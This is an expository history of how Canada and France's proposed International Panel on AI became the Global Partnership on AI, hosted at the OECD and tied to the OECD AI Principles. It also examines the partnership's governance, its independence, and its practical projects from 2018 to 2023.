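# The International Panel on AI, the OECD AI Principles and the choice of the OECD as host

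## The proposed panel and the OECD's AI principles, 2018 to May 2019

The International Panel on AI (IPAI) was an expert body that Canada and France proposed in 2018 to advise governments on artificial intelligence (AI). Its model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. The panel launched on 15 June 2020 under a new name, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), with 15 founding members. Its secretariat, the permanent staff who run a body's meetings, documents and budget, was based at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris.

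The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich market democracies. In May 2019, while Canada and France were still looking for partners, its members and six other countries adopted a set of principles on AI. GPAI later took those principles as its shared values, and in 2024 it merged with the OECD's own AI work. The two projects started within months of each other, but at first Canada and France wanted a body to study AI, while the OECD wanted a standard for it.

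### The Canadian and French plan

Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the think tank The Future Society, traced the idea for the panel to March 2018, when France's president, Emmanuel Macron, presented a national AI strategy (Miailhe (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*). The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research called it "un GIEC de l'IA" (GIEC is the French abbreviation for the IPCC) and wanted it to provide independent global expertise that could inform democratic debate.

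Canada joined on 7 June 2018, just before it hosted that year's summit of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. Canada's innovation minister, Navdeep Bains, and France's research minister, Frédérique Vidal, signed the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They called for an "international study group" of government experts and recognised specialists from science, industry and civil society. The group "must be able to work independently" when it analysed scientific, technical and socioeconomic information about AI. A "small permanent structure" would support it, but the ministers did not say whether that structure would also be independent. A task force would work out the group's scope and governance by the end of the year.

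The IPCC was a known model for such a group. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set it up to review published climate research from around the world. The IPCC says it does no research of its own. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may join, and 195 countries have. Governments help review the reports and make the main decisions about the work programme in plenary sessions. The reports underlie the UN climate negotiations, but the IPCC (2024) describes them as "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive", meaning that they discuss what different responses would entail and leave the choice to governments.

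Miailhe thought AI resembled climate change in its complexity and uncertainty, and hoped that a panel like the IPCC would build "a solid base of facts and benchmarks" on which countries in fierce competition could still agree. He also listed criticisms of the IPCC, chiefly that it was imprecise about how certain its findings were and paid too little attention to political and cultural context. He thought an AI panel would face the added difficulty of separating serious reports from scaremongering in the large literature outside peer-reviewed journals.

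Macron made the comparison before a UN audience on 12 November 2018, in a speech at the Internet Governance Forum in Paris. He promised to use France's G7 presidency in 2019 to create "an equivalent of the renowned IPCC for artificial intelligence" (Macron (2018), in *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*). He did not propose a host, but he wanted the OECD's full support, particularly on innovation, and that of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, on ethics. The OECD was therefore part of the French plan half a year before it adopted its AI principles, though as one of two supporting organisations.

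The mandate followed on 6 December 2018, at a G7 conference in Montréal. In the text that the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published, the panel's mission was "to support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", with human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth as its basis. It would write reports and assessments at its members' request and set up working groups. Its subjects would be progress in the science and technology of AI, the effects of AI on the economy, human rights, society as a whole and the diversity of cultures, and its part in relations between states.

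The two governments also promised that the panel would monitor and draw on work by the G7, the G20 group of large economies, the OECD and the UN, and look for gaps in it. Possible topics included data access, privacy and the future of work.

This plan already differed somewhat from the IPCC. A panel that guides the adoption of a technology comes closer to giving policy advice than the IPCC allows itself to, and a panel that writes on request depends on what its members choose to ask. Industry and civil society would also have a formal place in the proposed panel. The comparison with the IPCC still persisted, and it drew early opposition. In the week of the Montréal conference, Chivot predicted in *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI”* that the plan would set back global cooperation on AI.

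On 16 May 2019, after a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris, Bains and France's secretary of state for digital affairs, Cédric O, released a draft declaration with ten shared values and a one-page draft sheet on the panel's structure. They intended to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz that summer. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) lists Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union as having expressed interest, but not the United States, a G7 member.

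Under the draft, an annual high-level meeting would give the panel strategic direction. A steering committee of representatives from states, industry, science and civil society would meet two or three times a year and oversee the panel together with the participating countries. The experts would meet once a year in a "Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary", which would carry out the work plan and produce a report. Working groups under the plenary would cover topics such as governance, innovation and development. Participating countries would "commit to consider and advance the observations and conclusions" of the panel.

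The last element was the secretariat, which the two governments described differently. The Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses "independent Secretariat" throughout. The French government's English version, also titled *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, has only "Secretariat", and its French-language sheet, *Groupe international d'experts en intelligence artificielle*, has "un secrétariat". Canada's own news release of that day also omits "independent". The duties are the same in every version of the sheet: administrative help, a point of contact for participants, and oversight of relations with multilateral partners. No version specifies where the staff would be based or how they would be funded, and the Canadian one does not specify from whom they were to be independent.

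### The OECD Recommendation

The OECD already had staff, committees and an established way of making standards when it began its project on AI principles. Its governing Council consists of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024). Committees of national delegates prepare the Council's decisions, and the Committee on Digital Economy Policy dealt with AI. It had been collecting evidence on AI since 2016. In May 2018, some weeks before the Canada-France statement, it agreed to form an expert group to work out what a set of AI principles should contain.

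The committee was aiming at a Recommendation, which is not legally binding, unlike an OECD Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain. In the notes to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD nevertheless ascribes "great moral force" to Recommendations and expects Adherents, the countries that formally sign up, to do their utmost to carry them out. Members that do not intend to do so usually abstain. Countries outside the OECD may also adhere. The OECD (2019) cited its privacy guidelines as evidence that Recommendations can have influence, since they underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. This is the OECD's own assessment, and privacy is one of its strongest examples.

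The expert group had more than 50 members and was led by Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the digital committee. The OECD's list of participants includes officials from the US State and Commerce departments, the European Commission and about two dozen governments. It also includes people from IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind, OpenAI, trade unions, privacy organisations and UNESCO. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates took part although they were not OECD members. The list includes no Chinese or Indian institutions. Several participants were also connected to the proposed panel. France sent the national coordinator of its AI strategy. Canada sent Elissa Strome of the research institute CIFAR, who had publicly welcomed the study group in June 2018, and Miailhe was an invited expert.

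The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019: twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once in Dubai. It scoped the principles and worked out a shared description of an AI system and its life cycle, from design to operation. The definition governments adopted in 2019 covered any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The digital committee turned the group's final paper into a draft Recommendation, approved it at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019 and sent it to the Council.

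The Recommendation has ten points. The first five, the principles themselves, address everyone actively involved in building or running AI systems. The other five address governments.

| Point (2019 wording) | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | AI that benefits people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality |
| 1.2 Human-centred values and fairness | Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as room for a human to decide |
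| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | Enough information for people to know when they are dealing with AI and to challenge outcomes that harm them |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Systems that work safely throughout their life, with traceable data and decisions and continuous risk management |
| 1.5 Accountability | Answerability for how systems function and for respecting the other four principles |
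| 2.1 Investing in AI research and development | Long-term public money, encouragement of private investment, and open datasets |
| 2.2 Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | Infrastructure and safe, lawful ways to share data |
| 2.3 Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI | Controlled settings for testing systems, and rules that encourage innovation and competition |
| 2.4 Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Training, and support for workers whom AI displaces |
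| 2.5 International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Joint work on the principles, shared expertise, technical standards and comparable measurements |

Most of this is general, and phrases such as "appropriate to the context" leave much to the judgment of whoever applies it. The last point, 2.5, was the important one for the panel. Under it, governments should "work together in the OECD and other global and regional fora" to share knowledge about AI. They should also encourage "open multi-stakeholder initiatives to garner long-term expertise on AI", which bring in companies, researchers and civil society as well as states. The Canadian and French panel fitted that description closely, but the OECD is the only forum the governments named.

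The Council also instructed the digital committee to monitor how countries carried out the Recommendation, write practical guidance, and provide a forum for exchanging information on AI policy while taking account of work elsewhere. The OECD's background note to the text listed some of that other work, including "the initiative to build an International Panel on AI". The OECD planned to run much of the exchange through an AI Policy Observatory, an online hub with a database of national policies, which it meant to open in late 2019. It was now building a similar place to the one Canada and France had wanted their panel to be, where research results and best practices could be shared.

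### Two sets of shared values in one week

The Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019, six days after Bains and O released their draft declaration. All 36 OECD members signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, for a total of 42 countries. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from the same text.

Governments therefore had two statements of values for AI, both of which covered human rights, transparency, accountability and inclusive growth. The sponsors also described their projects in nearly the same words. Canada and France wanted the panel to be "a global reference point on AI", and the OECD's secretary-general, Angel Gurría, promised that the OECD principles would be "a global reference point for trustworthy AI". Canada and France adopted the OECD principles, as did every country that had expressed interest in the panel except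 India, which is not an OECD member. The European Commission backed the principles too.

The two texts had very different standing, however. The declaration was a draft for discussion, attached to a body that did not yet exist. The OECD text had been through an expert group and a committee of governments, and the United States supported it and had helped to write it. Fiona Alexander of the Commerce Department, one of the US officials involved in the drafting, wrote on the day of adoption that it matched the president's executive order on AI. In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, Alexander (2019) described the OECD as "unique in that its members share democratic values and a commitment to innovation", and said its staff and outside experts made it a place where Washington could keep promoting a "pro-innovation agenda". The panel had no comparable American endorsement,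 and Washington's objections to it, later reported in WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, were an obstacle to the G7 launch that Canada and France had planned for the summer.

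## How the OECD and G20 principles changed the negotiations, May 2019 to June 2020

Canada and France intended the draft Declaration of 16 May 2019 as the panel's founding text. Countries that joined would commit to its ten shared values and review both the Declaration and the panel's governance within three years of the launch. When 15 founding members launched GPAI in June 2020, their joint statement referred to the OECD Recommendation and did not mention the ten values.

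### Ten values and five principles

Most of the ten values had a counterpart somewhere in the OECD text, though not always among its five principles.

| Value in the draft Declaration | Closest OECD point |
|---|---|
| 3.1 Human-centric and ethical approach, grounded in human rights | 1.2 |
| 3.2 Multistakeholder approach | No principle, but 2.5 asks governments to encourage multi-stakeholder initiatives |
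| 3.3 Innovation, growth and well-being | 1.1, and the advice on research and innovation in 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 3.4 Sustainable development and the UN's 2030 Agenda | 1.1, without the Agenda |
| 3.5 Diversity and inclusion | 1.1 and 1.2 |
| 3.6 Transparency and openness | 1.3 for transparency, 2.1 for open datasets |
| 3.7 Trust and accountability | 1.5, and part of 1.4 |
| 3.8 Democratic values, processes and institutions | 1.2, for democratic values only |
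| 3.9 Digital divides | None, though 1.1 mentions reducing inequalities |
| 3.10 International scientific collaboration | 2.5, on sharing knowledge |

The Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* included some commitments that were not in the OECD principles. Participants would encourage investment in "open datasets, open models and open source software", whereas the OECD text covers only open datasets. They would work to close digital divides in access, skills and benefits, with a focus on developing countries and on women and girls. They would also protect democratic institutions, the free market, freedom of the press, access to information and room for civil society. Under the OECD principles, those who build and run AI systems should respect democratic values and the rule of law, but the principles do not cover the press or democratic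 institutions.

The largest gap in the Declaration, compared with the OECD Principles, was safety. The OECD made robustness, security and safety a separate principle, which covers even foreseeable misuse of a system. The Declaration does not use the word "safety" and includes digital security and data protection only as means to greater accountability. The OECD was also more specific about transparency. It wanted people harmed by an AI system to be able to challenge the outcome, while the Declaration refers only in general terms to the transparency of AI-based decisions.

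These differences partly reflect each text's intended audience. The Declaration was a political programme for governments, and its drafters conceded that the values might conflict and that participants would have to prioritise among them. The OECD's five principles were closer to a list of properties that a system and its operators should have, so they were easier to turn into technical work.

In the joint statement of 15 June 2020, the founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (2020) promised to support AI that respects human rights, basic freedoms and their shared democratic values, "as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI". They kept the formula of the 2018 mandate, from human rights to economic growth, but dropped open models, digital divides and press freedom. The statement covered safety by referring to the Recommendation. This reference also made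 GPAI dependent on the OECD, since only the OECD Council could amend the text that now defined GPAI's values.

Most of the founders had already made this commitment. Twelve of the 15 were OECD members and had adopted the Recommendation in May 2019, and the European Commission had backed it. The other two founders were India and Singapore, and India had by then accepted the five principles through the G20.

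### The G20 step

Japan chaired the G20 in 2019. On 8 and 9 June, less than three weeks after the OECD Council adopted the Recommendation, trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba and attached a set of "G20 AI Principles" to their statement (G20, 2019). The annex repeats all ten OECD points almost word for word, but the G20 "supports" only the five principles. It "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic usage means that it acknowledged them without endorsing them. At the Osaka summit on 28 and 29 June, G20 leaders welcomed "the non-binding G20 AI Principles" and named the OECD Recommendation as their origin (G20, 2019).

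The G20 added six countries to those supporting the principles: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Its other 13 national members had already signed the OECD text. Russia had taken part in the OECD's expert group, but no Chinese or Indian institution had, so two of the largest countries in AI now supported principles they had not helped draft.

That support may have meant little. The principles ask everyone who develops or runs AI to respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", and China and Russia accepted this without taking on any duty. Ministers and leaders both called the principles non-binding, and the annex leaves out the OECD Council's instruction to monitor how countries carry them out. Ministers offered instead to share information through the G20 Repository of Digital Policies, a collection begun under Argentina's presidency the year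 before. The G20 only noted the half of the principles containing point 2.5, which names the OECD as a place for governments to work together. China and Russia therefore recognised the OECD's text without giving the OECD any authority to check what they did with it.

Pressman and Lashinsky (2019), in *Data Sheet—Trump's Smart Move on Artificial Intelligence*, called the OECD principles "mostly fluffy stuff" a few days after their adoption, and Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019) described the version that the G20 endorsed as "extremely vague". The vagueness probably helped, because a more demanding text would have had trouble getting through the OECD and the G20 within six weeks, and the breadth of agreement made a rival list of values hard to justify. Neither the ministers' section on AI nor the leaders' paragraph mentioned the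 Canadian and French panel.

### From Paris to Biarritz

The G7's digital ministers had met in Paris on 15 May, the day before the Declaration came out, with Australia, Chile, India, New Zealand and three international organisations, including the OECD. According to the G7's *Chair's Summary*, participants "discussed" the panel and "welcomed" several existing initiatives, among them the OECD Recommendation, although the OECD Council would not adopt it for another week. France, which held the presidency, moved the question of the panel to the sherpas, the officials who negotiate for leaders before a summit.

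The Biarritz launch that the Government of Canada had promised in May did not happen. On 26 August the leaders of the G7, Australia, Chile, India and South Africa, meeting together with the OECD's secretary-general, issued the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019). Its paragraph on international AI work has three elements that bear on the panel:

- The leaders "acknowledge" what they call "the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative proposed by Canada and France", together with "other related initiatives".
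- They "welcome the willingness of the OECD to support our work" on AI, and tie that support to its Recommendation.
- They will "continue to explore ways" to share multidisciplinary research results and best practices on AI and to bring international initiatives together.

The word "panel" had disappeared, and with it the allusion to the IPCC. The wording of the last element comes almost directly from the first point of the draft Declaration, which had made sharing research results and convening initiatives the purpose of the panel. At Biarritz, the G7 as a whole took on this work, which the OECD would support, and the partnership was one initiative among several.

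The promise was easy to keep. The *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020) counted three out of four broadly defined actions as full compliance, and rated every G7 member, including the United States, fully compliant.

Canada went ahead although the partnership had not been launched. Byrd records that on 6 September 2019 Bains and Québec's minister of international relations, Nadine Girault, announced a centre of expertise in Montréal to serve the partnership. The federal government promised C$10 million over five years and Québec another C$5 million.

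### An OECD secretariat, without the United States

The next step was the Global Forum on AI for Humanity, which France held in Paris from 28 to 30 October 2019 for about 450 people from 24 countries. Malik Ghallab, a French AI researcher who helped organise it, told CNRS Le Journal in *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable* that the IPCC had inspired the new body but that the two would work differently. He expected the body to have a council of participating countries, a steering committee of experts and state representatives, and a permanent secretariat that would rely on an organisation such as the OECD.

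Macron was more definite. According to the chronology in the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, he announced at the forum that the OECD would host the secretariat and that two centres of expertise, in Montréal and Paris, would support GPAI. Inria, the French national institute for computer science, would run the Paris centre. Canada had earlier promised an "independent Secretariat", but the plan was now to place it inside an existing organisation.

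Science|Business reported in November that the OECD would organise agendas and work plans and support the two centres. Four working groups would cover responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The talks had so far involved mainly French and Canadian officials. Japan had expressed interest in May, but its vice-minister for innovation policy, Koichi Akaishi, said that his government was not taking part yet because the idea was "not so clear for us at the moment". He also mentioned UNESCO as a possible forum because its members come from all over the world.

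Japan did not hesitate for long. A Canadian spokesperson told WIRED that by January 2020 the six G7 members other than the United States, including Japan, were meeting every two weeks with several other interested countries and hoped to launch the partnership early that year. Cédric O had raised the matter with Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, in Washington in December 2019, and complained afterwards of "a common consensus but for one country".

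Lynne Parker, Kratsios's deputy, told WIRED she feared that the group "could be too heavy-handed" and would discourage people from developing and using AI at all. She also thought it would duplicate the OECD, which already had its AI principles and a network of experts to advise its members. She approved of those principles partly because she thought they were not too restrictive.

The first objection was hard to reconcile with GPAI's design, since its advice would be non-binding and it would have no means of regulating companies. O's main response was that democracies would need some common rules if they did not want a Chinese model of AI, in which the state uses the technology to control the population. The second objection was stronger, because GPAI's mandate did overlap with the OECD's plans, for example in working groups and the exchange of best practices. France and Canada replied that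 the OECD would partly support GPAI and that GPAI would complement the OECD's other AI work. Parker complained of duplication more than two months after Macron had announced that the OECD would host the secretariat, so the choice of host had evidently not resolved Washington's concern.

### The American reversal

The United States changed its position in the last week of May 2020, when it was chairing the G7. Kratsios said in Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020) that the Trump administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but wanted this one as a check on China, which he accused of using AI in ways that conflicted with American and allied values. He compared the agreement to the previous year's effort to limit Chinese influence over 5G networks. A *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece of 27 May, which the White House excerpted as *Artificial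 Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), made the same case and also cited reports that the Chinese Communist Party was using AI to punish critics of its response to the pandemic.

China cannot be the whole explanation for the US decision to join. O had made much the same argument in January, while Parker was still objecting. Relations between Washington and Beijing had worsened by May, over the pandemic and a new security law for Hong Kong, which may have given the argument more force. But Kratsios also pointed to changes in the body itself. In an Associated Press report carried as WIC News' *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020), he said that American negotiators had worked hard to establish that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". The US side also told Bloomberg that it had first refused partly because it feared a conflict with the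 OECD's framework. The new group would now ask its members to follow the OECD principles.

These two changes answered Parker's objections fairly closely. A body without a policy-making role could hardly be heavy-handed, and one that used the OECD's principles would not compete with them. However, China had supported the same five principles at Osaka, so excluding it would have to depend on membership rather than on the principles.

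The G7's science and technology ministers agreed on 28 May to launch the partnership, which they tied at first to the recovery from COVID-19, and it launched on 15 June. In their joint statement, the founders assigned "scientific and technical work" to GPAI and "international AI policy leadership" to the OECD, and said that the first would strengthen the evidence for the second. The draft of May 2019 would have had the panel's participants promise to consider and advance the experts' conclusions, but the founders made no such promise. The OECD's secretary-general, Angel Gurría, called GPAI "an initiative grounded in the OECD AI Principles" in a press release that Explore AI Ethics (2020) reproduced. The host agreement was still unfinished, and the OECD (2020) expected to complete the arrangements "in the coming days".

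### Why the OECD became the host

Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) is the fullest account of the choice of the OECD as host by someone close to it. Andrew Wyckoff, who wrote it, was the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation from July 2009 to July 2023, according to his curriculum vitae, Brookings' *Andrew W. Wyckoff* (2023). He held the post throughout the negotiations, and his directorate's work included AI. He was well placed to know what governments asked of the OECD, but he was also arguing for GPAI's merger with his former employer.

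According to Wyckoff, the United States supported hosting GPAI at the OECD so that GPAI would coordinate closely with the OECD's own AI work, and suggested the OECD principles as GPAI's foundation. He also writes that US membership led to the name change, because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change.

The dates do not fit this account very well. Macron announced the OECD secretariat in October 2019, seven months before the United States agreed to join, and the new name was in the Biarritz text two months before that, so neither the secretariat nor the name can have been a consequence of American membership. Wyckoff also misdates two G7 presidencies, putting Canada's in 2017 and France's in 2018. They were in 2018 and 2019, as the ministers' declaration of the G7 (2020) confirms.

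A weaker version of his claim is more plausible. The United States had stayed out of the panel since at least May 2019, and it was one of the governments that agreed to the Biarritz text. Canada and France had good reason to drop a name that reminded the White House of climate science, and to choose a host that American officials had praised as pro-innovation, before the United States had promised anything in return. The Biarritz text does not explain the new name, so this remains an inference. American influence is easier to see in the choice of values. When the United States joined GPAI, the OECD principles appeared publicly as principles that members should follow, and they addressed an objection that American officials had made in public.

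The OECD also had practical advantages as a host that did not depend on Washington. The G7 has no permanent staff and changes its chair every year, and the United States, the one government opposed to GPAI, was due to take over in 2020. The OECD had a legal identity, employees, offices in Paris and a growing AI programme. Governments could also fund an international organisation much more easily than a centre belonging to the Canadian or French state. Brookings describes the difficulty of funding such a centre as nearly insurmountable, though not everyone involved foresaw how much money GPAI would need. UNESCO, the alternative that Akaishi had mentioned, was a poor fit for a coalition of democracies that hoped to include the United States, because China and Russia were members and the United States had left at the end of 2018.

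Wyckoff himself writes that Canada and France chose the OECD for its "legal and administrative convenience", but had really wanted an independent institution under their own leadership. The plan Macron announced in October 2019 suggests how they tried to have both. The OECD would host the secretariat, while the two centres that supported the experts and their projects would stay in Montréal and Paris, funded by Canada and France.

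## What hosting at the OECD meant for independence and focus, 2020 to 2023

Once GPAI started work in 2020, its independence depended on its relationships with the OECD as host, with the member governments, and with Canada and France as founders.

GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) is the most complete version of the rules. The GPAI Council, the assembly of member governments, approved this revision in Tokyo on 22 November 2022. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) and the launch documents confirm that much of the structure was older, but some important clauses can be confirmed only from 2022.

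### Independence from the OECD

The OECD hosted GPAI under a memorandum of understanding with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023 (GPAI, 2024). The other 13 founding members were not parties to it. The 2022 Terms refer to an agreement between the OECD and GPAI's members as a whole, but the three-party memorandum was still in force in 2023.

On launch day, the OECD (2020) said it expected the secretariat to support the Council and the Steering Committee, where governments and experts met, and to keep in touch with the centres in Montréal and Paris. It also expected to be a permanent observer on GPAI's governing bodies and to have its experts take part in the working groups.

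GPAI's separation from its host was clearest in its publications. GPAI's Terms required each one to carry a disclaimer that GPAI was "a separate entity from the OECD" and that its opinions were not those of the OECD or its members. The practice was probably older than this requirement, since GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* for 2022, written before the Council met in Tokyo, already carried the disclaimer.

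The secretariat also had a limited job. It prepared meetings and documents for governments, ran the election of the Council's chair, gathered background on countries that wanted to join and informed members about AI policy analysis elsewhere. It could coordinate administrative matters across GPAI, "not including any technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. This exclusion can be confirmed only from 2022, although the launch documents had already made the two centres responsible for supporting the experts. The exclusion was GPAI's best protection against its host's influence, because OECD staff who did not work on the reports could not easily affect their findings.

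GPAI was less separate from the OECD in administration and money. The head of its secretariat, Alan Paic, was based at the OECD, and OECD rules applied when members lent staff or when the secretariat handled project funds. Members paid for the secretariat through voluntary contributions, which were expected to be equal under the 2022 Terms. According to Brookings, the uncertain budget led to frequent staff turnover and slowed GPAI's early work. The uncertainty was a weakness in GPAI's funding more than a means of OECD control, but difficulty keeping staff makes a body more dependent on its host.

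The OECD also had better access than any other outside body. Its staff could attend every meeting and contribute to the substance of agenda items. OECD members could jointly send a "rapporteur" to the Steering Committee, and GPAI's secretariat briefed the OECD's digital committee and its working party on AI about the scope and direction of GPAI projects. India Education Diary reported in *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer* that UNESCO became an observer in December 2020, the only international organisation besides the OECD to have done so at that time. The 2022 Terms allowed other organisations to observe for one year or at single meetings. Observers, including the OECD, had no vote.

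The OECD was also to be invited to every working group, partly "to avoid duplication of the OECD's Programme of Work". OECD experts had been expected in the groups since the launch, but it is certain only from 2022 that avoiding duplication was a stated purpose. A group could still pursue a topic the OECD was working on if governments approved it, but most of those governments were also OECD members and had little reason to pay for the same work twice. The Terms could not bind the OECD, and they contained no request that it avoid GPAI's topics.

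India, which was about to take over GPAI's chair, seems to have wanted GPAI to be more independent. Officials from GPAI and the Indian and Japanese governments discussed GPAI's future at a UN internet forum in October 2023. According to the automatically generated summary in Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023), the Indian side hoped that GPAI would have an "independent identity" like that of the World Health Organization in health.

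### Independence from governments

Member governments had much more power over GPAI than the OECD did. Under GPAI's Terms, ministers met once a year as the Ministerial Council and approved the themes for the experts' work. Their officials met three times a year as the Executive Council, which approved projects and budgets and appointed the experts. A decision normally needed a two-thirds majority if any member objected.

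The experts' independence had some protection, since they served for three years as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers or countries. Each government could nominate up to three experts, and other candidates could nominate themselves. GPAI admitted its first 15 self-nominated experts in 2021. The work was unpaid, and GPAI expected experts to spend six to eight hours a month on working group meetings.

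Governments gained more control between 2021 and 2022. In November 2021 the Steering Committee had five government representatives and six from outside government; under the new Terms it had six of each. The committee had also assessed membership applications and set up the working groups. In 2022 both tasks went to the Executive Council, where only governments had seats, and the committee could give its views or make proposals. The change was modest, since the Council had always had the final say, but outside members lost their majority on the only body where they and governments made decisions together.

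Governments had much less control over what the experts concluded. The project leaders had to approve each report unanimously, and the working group's experts had "sole responsibility" for it. Each report had to list everyone who approved it. Ministers could welcome and discuss the report, but the Terms gave them no vote on its text.

The Responsible AI working group proposed a project for 2023 to map practices that bring gender equality and diversity into the design and use of AI. Under the 2022 Terms, a report from such a project would have gone through these steps.

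| Step | Procedure | Who could stop or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The experts suggest themes, the government next in line for the chair drafts a proposal, and ministers decide | The Executive Council could change the proposal, and ministers could reject it |
| Project | The working group proposes the project, and the Steering Committee puts it into an annual work plan | The committee could change it after consulting the group, and the Executive Council could refuse it |
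| Outside help | A support centre arranges significant funding or collaboration | Any one government could block the collaboration |
| Draft | The group sends a draft or progress report to the Steering Committee and Executive Council | Both could comment, but neither had a right to rewrite it |
| Approval | At least three experts lead the project, and all of them must agree to the report | Any project leader could withhold approval |
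| Review | The full Multistakeholder Expert Group reviews the report before it goes to the Council | The experts could ask for changes, but the Terms did not specify a veto |
| Publication | The report comes out with its disclaimer, and ministers may base a statement on it | Ministers could decline to act on it |

The OECD could comment in the working group and in committee meetings, but it could not stop the report at any stage. Governments had their strongest powers before the research began. If they disliked the conclusions, they could ignore them, leave the subject out of the next work plan or decline to reappoint the experts. The rule on outside help was the strictest, because a single government acting alone could deprive an approved project of money or a partner.

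### Independence from Canada and France

The centres in Montréal (CEIMIA) and Paris (run by Inria) were closer to the experts' daily work than the secretariat was. According to the OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI takes off*, from the time of the launch, Montréal supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and Paris supported those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. GPAI's founding members asked the two centres for "administrative and research support", while the 2022 Terms renamed them Expert Support Centres and described their purpose as operational and administrative assistance.

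Brookings counts this structure as one of GPAI's three main problems. The others are an unstable budget and, most fundamentally, a mission that participants understood differently. Brookings argues that Canada and France in effect oversaw and organised all the substantive work, so other members felt little ownership of GPAI and had no clear way to contribute.

The formal rules support only part of this criticism. The centres could not approve a theme, project or report, and the Executive Council decided which groups each centre would serve. But the centres had a lot of practical influence. In 2021 they ran the competition for self-nominated experts, although the Steering Committee made the selection. By 2022 they also ran the elections for the experts' chair and the non-governmental members of the Steering Committee, helped with the annual report and managed outside money for projects.

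The founders, France and Canada, also provided the initial project funding, according to Digital Watch's automated summary. The Montréal centre had a domestic purpose as well. Mila's *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence officially launched* describes an agreement between Canada and Québec under which GPAI would help highlight Québec's AI sector.

Other countries also took part in substantial work. AI Singapore gave technical support to a project for small businesses, and the United Kingdom funded a data catalogue for reducing carbon emissions. These examples suggest that Canada and France did not organise everything, though both contributions went to groups that the Canadian and French centres supported.

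The 2022 Terms allowed two ways to spread the work. National AI institutes could support particular projects if the Executive Council agreed, and members could establish more support centres with ministers' approval. Japan proposed a centre in Tokyo and promised money and staff. CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025), which covers the year to March 2024, counts three centres, so for most of GPAI's first four years only the two founders hosted support centres.

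### Practical projects in place of policy

Under the 2018 mandate, the panel was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", and many people expected this to include advice on policy. When GPAI launched in June 2020, BetaKit's *Canada, France officially launch global initiative to advance responsible use of AI* still described it as a partnership "to guide policy development". Under paragraph 7 of its Terms, however, GPAI would focus on the application of AI and on putting the OECD principles into practice, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and would stay out of national defence.

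The paragraph is only known to have existed since November 2022, but GPAI had been moving in this direction since its launch. Its *General Introduction* slides (November 2020) describe GPAI as "project-oriented" and refer to collaboration on "applied AI issues".

The same Terms kept parts of the earlier plan. GPAI was still to assess "scientific, technical and socio-economic information" about AI, along with "options for adaptation and mitigation", a phrase from climate policy that recalls the IPCC. Projects were to help inform members' policy-making, and working groups could make practical recommendations. An expert could reasonably expect from these clauses to advise governments on policy, but paragraph 7 left the limits of that advice unclear.

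In their 2022 annual report, GPAI's experts describe a climate project that began with a roadmap for using AI against climate change. The Responsible AI group followed it with a guide for the electricity industry, the first of four planned industry guides. The group also worked with the OECD on a report about the environmental effects of AI computing.

The Future of Work group collected 140 examples of AI in workplaces in more than 15 countries over three years. In another project, it drew up ten principles for fair work with AI through consultation among governments, employers and workers. These applied the OECD's general principles to working conditions, which was close to the request in paragraph 7. The next step was to study how one organisation adopted them.

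The Innovation and Commercialisation group made an online portal to help small businesses find AI products and suppliers, and France, Germany, Poland and Singapore tested it. The Data Governance group worked on ways to share data, including technologies that allow analysis without exposing personal information. Like the portal, this was practical work that governments could use without changing any laws.

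A project on social media went less smoothly. Its experts designed a way for companies to study whether their recommendation systems push users towards terrorist and violent extremist content, and to publish the results without revealing personal data or trade secrets. They won support in two international forums for pilot projects, but a study inside a company was still on their plan for 2023, and GPAI had no power to make a company take part.

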